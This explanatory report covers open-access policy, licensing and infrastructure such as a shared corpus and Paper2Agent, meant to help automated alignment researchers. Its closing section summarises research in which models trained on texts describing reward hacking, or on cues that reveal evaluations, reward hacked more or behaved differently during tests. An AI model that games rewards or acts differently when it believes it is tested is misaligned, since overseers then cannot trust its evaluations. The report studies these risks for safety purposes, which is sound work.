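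Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep safety research private. A paper that explains how to get around a model's safeguards could help attackers. Other safety research can also make models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as an alignment technique and helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

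The LessWrong post suggests that most unpublished work probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper. If so, AI agents could help by drafting reports on small results and failed experiments. But this wouldn't lead companies to release work they withhold for commercial or security reasons.

The post also points to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies could share sensitive safety research with each other. Companies might agree to that more readily than to full publication, but university groups, independent researchers and the agents working for them would still have no access.

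## What open-access policy would change

Open-access rules would mainly help alignment researchers who draw on psychology, neuroscience and engineering, since almost all alignment research is already free to read. The field would probably gain more from a well-kept collection of its own papers and posts, with clear licences and working code, which would also cost much less.

### US rules for federally funded papers

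In August 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told federal agencies to make the papers they fund free to read as soon as a journal publishes them. Until then, publishers could keep such papers behind a paywall for up to 12 months. Researchers comply by putting the accepted manuscript in a government archive such as PubMed Central. This version has passed peer review but lacks the journal's final layout. OSTP also asked for machine-readable formats.

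The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the progress of nine of them. GAO's *Federal Research* (2026) reports that seven had updated their plans or policies by April 2026, and five of those fully followed OSTP's guidance. The other two, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Agriculture, had not specified how readers may use a paper beyond reading it. NSF's omission matters for alignment because NSF funds computing research.

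The National Institutes of Health (NIH) open-access rule, in force since July 2025, may help alignment researchers. NIH funds research on the brain and mental health, so an automated alignment researcher studying trust in chatbots could well need a paper that NIH funded. But the rule won't provide access to a questionnaire from 1985, or to a study that no federal agency funded.

Agencies charge nothing for deposits, but publishers may charge the authors. Almost all the commercial publishers GAO interviewed said they would offer federally funded authors only options with a publication charge. OSTP put the average charge in 2024 at about $3,025 in fully open journals and $4,072 in hybrid ones. *Guide for Authors Complying with U.S. Federal Agency Public Access*, from the open-access advocacy group SPARC, stresses that many publishers let authors deposit manuscripts without an extra fee. Both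 accounts can be right, because SPARC's also includes scholarly societies and university presses.

Federal grants may soon stop covering most publication costs. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets spending rules for agencies, proposed this change in May 2026. PLOS (2026), a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, objected that it would affect how the public can read and reuse federally funded research. A stopgap spending bill blocks the proposal but runs only until 11 December 2026, according to Academy (2026), which represents medical imaging researchers.

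On 3 December 2026, NIH also announced a coming draft policy that would require all the researchers it supports to share results on preprint servers (NIH, 2026). According to *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints* (Marcum, 2026), they would post each paper when they submit it to a journal. An agent could then read a new psychology experiment months before a journal publishes it, along with some studies that no journal ever accepts.

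A preprint doesn't satisfy NIH's access rule, because the law behind the rule calls for peer-reviewed manuscripts. Marcum, who sits on the board of a group that promotes preprints, wants NIH to accept preprints that have passed independent peer review. Marcum also wants NIH to help pay for the servers and the reviewing, which seems wise given that rising submissions have strained arXiv.

### Funders in Europe and the Gates Foundation

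European funders generally ask for an open licence as well as free access. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires grant holders to put peer-reviewed papers in a repository by the time of publication, normally under CC BY. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder in Britain, has a similar rule for journal articles submitted since April 2022. Authors can comply by publishing open access in the journal or by depositing the accepted manuscript in a repository.

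Many European funders have also turned against hybrid journals. GAO reports that at the start of 2025, cOAlition S, a group of national funders, stopped letting its researchers pay these journals' open-access charges. The group objected that institutions were paying the same journals twice, once to read and once to publish.

The Gates Foundation went further that year. It stopped paying publication charges and began requiring grant holders to post a preprint under CC BY or a similar licence. The foundation mostly funds health and development, so few of the papers it supports bear on alignment. But organisations that fund alignment research could copy the policy at almost no cost, since most of their researchers already post preprints.

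### Why free to read is not free to mine

US agencies receive the papers they fund under a federal purpose licence, which lets the government use them for federal purposes and authorise others to do so. An agency might be able to authorise safety researchers to mine the papers, but the scope of this power is uncertain. The licence gives ordinary readers no right to copy or republish them, and none of the agencies that GAO reviewed requires authors to choose an open licence.

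The most permissive common licence, CC BY, requires only that users give credit. CC BY-NC-ND also prohibits commercial use ("NC") and sharing altered versions ("ND", for "no derivatives").

| What a research group wants to do | CC BY | CC BY-NC-ND | Free to read, with no open licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put the full text in a public corpus | Yes, with credit | Yes, if unaltered, credited and non-commercial | Only with permission |
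| Publish a translated or edited version | Yes, with credit | Only with permission | Only with permission |
| Copy it for a company's commercial research | Yes, with credit when sharing it | Only with permission | Only with permission |

Copyright exceptions let German universities mine papers whatever the licence. The licence matters more to groups without a clear exception, such as US companies, and to anyone who wants to share copies. Some scientists prefer a no-derivatives licence because they fear that somebody will rework their paper to support a claim they never made.

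Free access without an open licence can also end. During the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 50 publishers and societies made papers on the disease free through PubMed Central. About a third of those papers remain there permanently. The rest disappeared from the archive after their custom licences expired in May 2023, according to GAO.

Many alignment preprints are free to read but have no open licence. arXiv lets authors choose a licence, and the default one allows arXiv to distribute a paper but doesn't allow readers to republish it. Authors could fix this for new papers by selecting CC BY when they submit. Forums could require CC BY for new posts, as the Effective Altruism Forum did in December 2022.

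### Seven measures compared

Policymakers, funders and the field itself could take several measures, each of which removes a different obstacle.

| Measure | Whom it would help most | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate open access | People without subscriptions who need journal papers | About $3,000 to $4,000 a paper, or much less if authors deposit manuscripts | Most older papers, and websites that block bots |
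| Open licences | Groups that store, share or mine many papers | Almost nothing for preprints | Papers already out under other terms |
| A wider mining exception | Companies, and nonprofits whose contracts forbid mining | Publishers' income from AI licences | Papers that the user has no right to open |
| Publicly negotiated AI access | Universities, public institutes and, if the deal includes them, independent researchers | Fees to publishers | Publishers outside the deal |
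| Deposit of posts with stable identifiers | Agents that search scholarly indexes | Minutes per post, plus the running of an archive | The quality of the posts |
| A shared alignment corpus | AARs on almost any alignment project | Staff to keep it current | Closed journals and unpublished company research |
| Papers as runnable tools | AARs that need to reproduce a method | About $14 in one case, plus computing power | Papers without working code |

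A wider copyright exception for text and data mining would help nonprofits and companies only if it also overrode contracts that forbid mining, as the EU's exception for research organisations does.

Under publicly negotiated access, a library consortium or funder would buy AI rights for all eligible researchers in a single deal. Individual access to Elsevier's LeapSpace costs $32 a month, so 1,000 alignment researchers would pay $384,000 a year. A bulk deal might be cheaper per person, but it would have to cover AI agents as well as people. The buyer could insist on full texts instead of short passages and on access for people without a university post.

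The corpus, the identifiers and the runnable tools look like the best investments for alignment in particular. They deal with literature that AARs use on nearly every project, and the field could start on them without new laws or agreements with publishers. Negotiated access would come next, for projects on human trust and for safety cases.

### A shared corpus of alignment work

The Alignment Research Dataset is a useful start. It grew out of a collection that Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022, and volunteers connected with the website AISafety.info took over its upkeep. Anyone can download it, and its papers, forum posts, blog posts and transcripts share one format, with fields such as title, author, date, source and text, so software can search them. Its maintainers have described it as a work in progress. AARs could browse a full local copy. That arrangement worked best for sharing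 findings in the weak-to-strong study, though papers are much longer than those findings.

Keeping the corpus current is harder than starting it. New work appears every day, and somebody has to decide what counts as alignment research. The 2022 classifier isn't accurate enough to do this alone, so it would need help from people or a newer model. The maintainers would also have to match posts to later versions of the same work, record corrections and store each item's licence. If an author hasn't allowed republication, the maintainers could list the item and link to it.

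As a rough guess, two full-time staff and some computing would cost $500,000 a year. GAO estimates that the agencies it reviewed spent about $295 million on publication charges in 2024, nearly 600 times as much.

Stable identifiers would make it much easier to match versions. Blog posts can have them too. Marcum's post about the NIH plan, for example, has its own DOI and a recommended citation. Zenodo, a free research archive at the physics laboratory CERN, gives a DOI to almost any research document and a separate one to each later version. If the Alignment Forum automatically registered a DOI for every post, an author wouldn't have to turn a post into a paper just to make it easy to cite.

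### Papers as runnable tools

An agent that has found a paper still has to get the method working. Paper2Agent, which Miao, Davis and colleagues presented in *Nature* in September 2026, converts a paper and its code into tools that an agent can run. *Reimagining research papers as interactive and reliable AI agents* (Downes, 2026) quotes their prediction that papers will one day include an "agent availability" section, like the data and code sections many have now.

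*PDF больше недостаточно. Учёные превращают статьи в работающих ИИ-агентов* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a system that turns papers into working AI agents. The system gathers a paper and its supplementary files, data and code. It packages the paper's methods as functions that an agent can call through the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Wiley's connector also uses. It then runs each function on the paper's own examples and compares the output with the original numbers and images. If a function keeps failing after several repairs, the system leaves it out.

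Paper2Agent produced a complete agent for 74 of 100 papers in computational biology. The failures came mainly from missing or broken code, missing data or models, software conflicts, and scripts that couldn't handle new inputs. On 300 questions based on the papers' tutorials, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 91.2% correctly with Paper2Agent and 80.3% with direct access to the paper and code. The newer Sonnet 4.6 reached 86.3% with direct access alone, so a better model made up about half of the difference.

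The system also works outside biology, averaging 98.1% accuracy on 42 tasks from ten papers in AI, statistics and other fields. When a paper has no usable code, the system builds a searchable store of the paper's text, tables and figures, and it answered 89 of 100 questions correctly this way. But these tests mostly measure whether an agent can repeat existing calculations, which is easier than applying a method to a new problem.

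Preparing the tools for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, took about 45 minutes and cost about $14. At that price, preparing tools for all 66 works that Chen and colleagues cited would cost about $924. However, some of those works have no code, and an automated alignment researcher would still need computing power to run the training methods.

Tested implementations could help agents in ways that free access to papers does not. With one for SDPO, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 might not have given up on the method in Epoch AI's test. Organisations that fund alignment research could therefore require working code as well as a preprint. An agent using that code would still have to test whether the method works on its own target model.

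### The objection that open access costs too much

GAO expects spending on publication charges to grow sharply. If every paper from the agencies it reviewed had carried a charge in 2024, the agencies would have spent between $607 million and $715 million instead of $295 million. From 2026 to 2030, the total could reach $3 billion to $4.5 billion. These estimates assume that past trends continue, and they would change if charges were capped or if grants could not be used to pay them.

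Costs are rising in Europe as well. In *The biggest structural threat to Open Access is (still) researchers*, Neylon (2026) presents projections for Sweden made with Bianca Kramer. If current arrangements continued, publishing costs there would rise from about €80 million in 2024 to €140 million a year by 2032, or about 7% a year. Expanding the agreements to make every paper open would bring the figure to just over €150 million, so most of the increase would come even without full open access.

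Neylon considers these costs unaffordable and expects libraries to cut back their agreements with publishers. Researchers might then accept a journal's default terms, including limits on depositing manuscripts, and the share of papers that are free to read could fall steeply. Free archives may not make up for the loss, because many of their records appear to describe a paper without including its full text.

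The cost also falls unevenly. Twenter (2026) lists early-career investigators among those affected in *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds*. Ryus and Melnick (2026) warn in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* that a rule giving more people access to research may reduce the number who can afford to publish it.

Charging authors can lower quality too, because a publisher earns more by accepting more papers. In 2021, Wiley bought a publisher of more than 200 open journals, and it later retracted over 11,000 papers after discovering large-scale fraud. An agent that relies on free papers could easily use fraudulent ones before they are retracted.

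Cost is a strong argument against paying publishers to make each paper open access, but a much weaker one against preprints and deposited manuscripts, which give an agent nearly the same text. A $4,072 publishing charge saves money overall only if at least 136 teams would otherwise have bought the article for $30. A specialised paper on safety engineering may never attract that many buyers. Archives and preprint servers also need staff and money, but far less per paper.

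### The objection that open papers also help capabilities research

Open-access policy would make papers free to everyone, including people who work on making AI systems more powerful. Alignment techniques can also serve that purpose, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Open access could therefore speed up both safety and capabilities research and leave safety no further ahead.

Open access to journal papers would probably do little to speed up capabilities research. Capabilities researchers already get most of what they need from arXiv and conferences, and a large AI company can easily pay for the rest. Removing paywalls would mostly help people with little money, including independent safety researchers. The papers they would gain access to, on safety cases or how people come to trust machines, are also of limited use for making a model more capable, although a study of trust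 could help a company design a more persuasive chatbot.

The objection applies more to runnable tools for training methods, because a tested version of a general technique such as SDPO would help almost anyone who trains models. Funders could start with tools for measuring bad behavior, monitoring agents and checking safety evidence, because these tools are more useful for safety than for performance.

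### Safety research in training data

A model that learns from papers about its own safety tests might later recognize such a test and behave well only while it lasts. It might also pick up bad behavior from descriptions of misbehaving AI. A shared corpus could make both risks worse by putting the most relevant documents in one place.

In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The model reward hacked more often after training on documents that described this behavior as typical of it. Standard training afterward removed the most serious cases, though subtler effects could remain.

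An experiment by Tim Hua and colleagues relates more closely to the worry about tests. They trained a model on documents that said it wrote code differently during evaluations and named a cue that always indicated a test. After further training, the model wrote code differently in situations it classified as tests. This shows that a model can learn to behave differently during tests, but the researchers set out to produce that behavior, and ordinary papers would probably have a weaker effect.

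Other evidence suggests that developers can counteract the harm by adding other text to the training data. Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. More text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't erase them.

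Open-access rules would add little to the risk of models learning about safety research in training, because almost all alignment research is already online. Paywalls are also poor protection. *AI and Open Access* (Suber, 2026) points to a poster that calls it a misconception that paywalls keep papers out of AI training. Hiding safety research would make it harder for people to check, and models might learn about it anyway.

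A labelled corpus could reduce the risk by giving developers a list of documents to leave out of training. Some authors already add a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find and remove a document. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them. Testers have got GPT-4 to reproduce a widely used one, which suggests OpenAI didn't remove every marked document.

If developers did filter the papers out of the training corpus, AARs could still look them up while working. A model under test would then know less about the tests, provided it couldn't search for them itself. Developers would also have to keep AARs' logs out of later training data, since the logs may contain the full text of the filtered papers.
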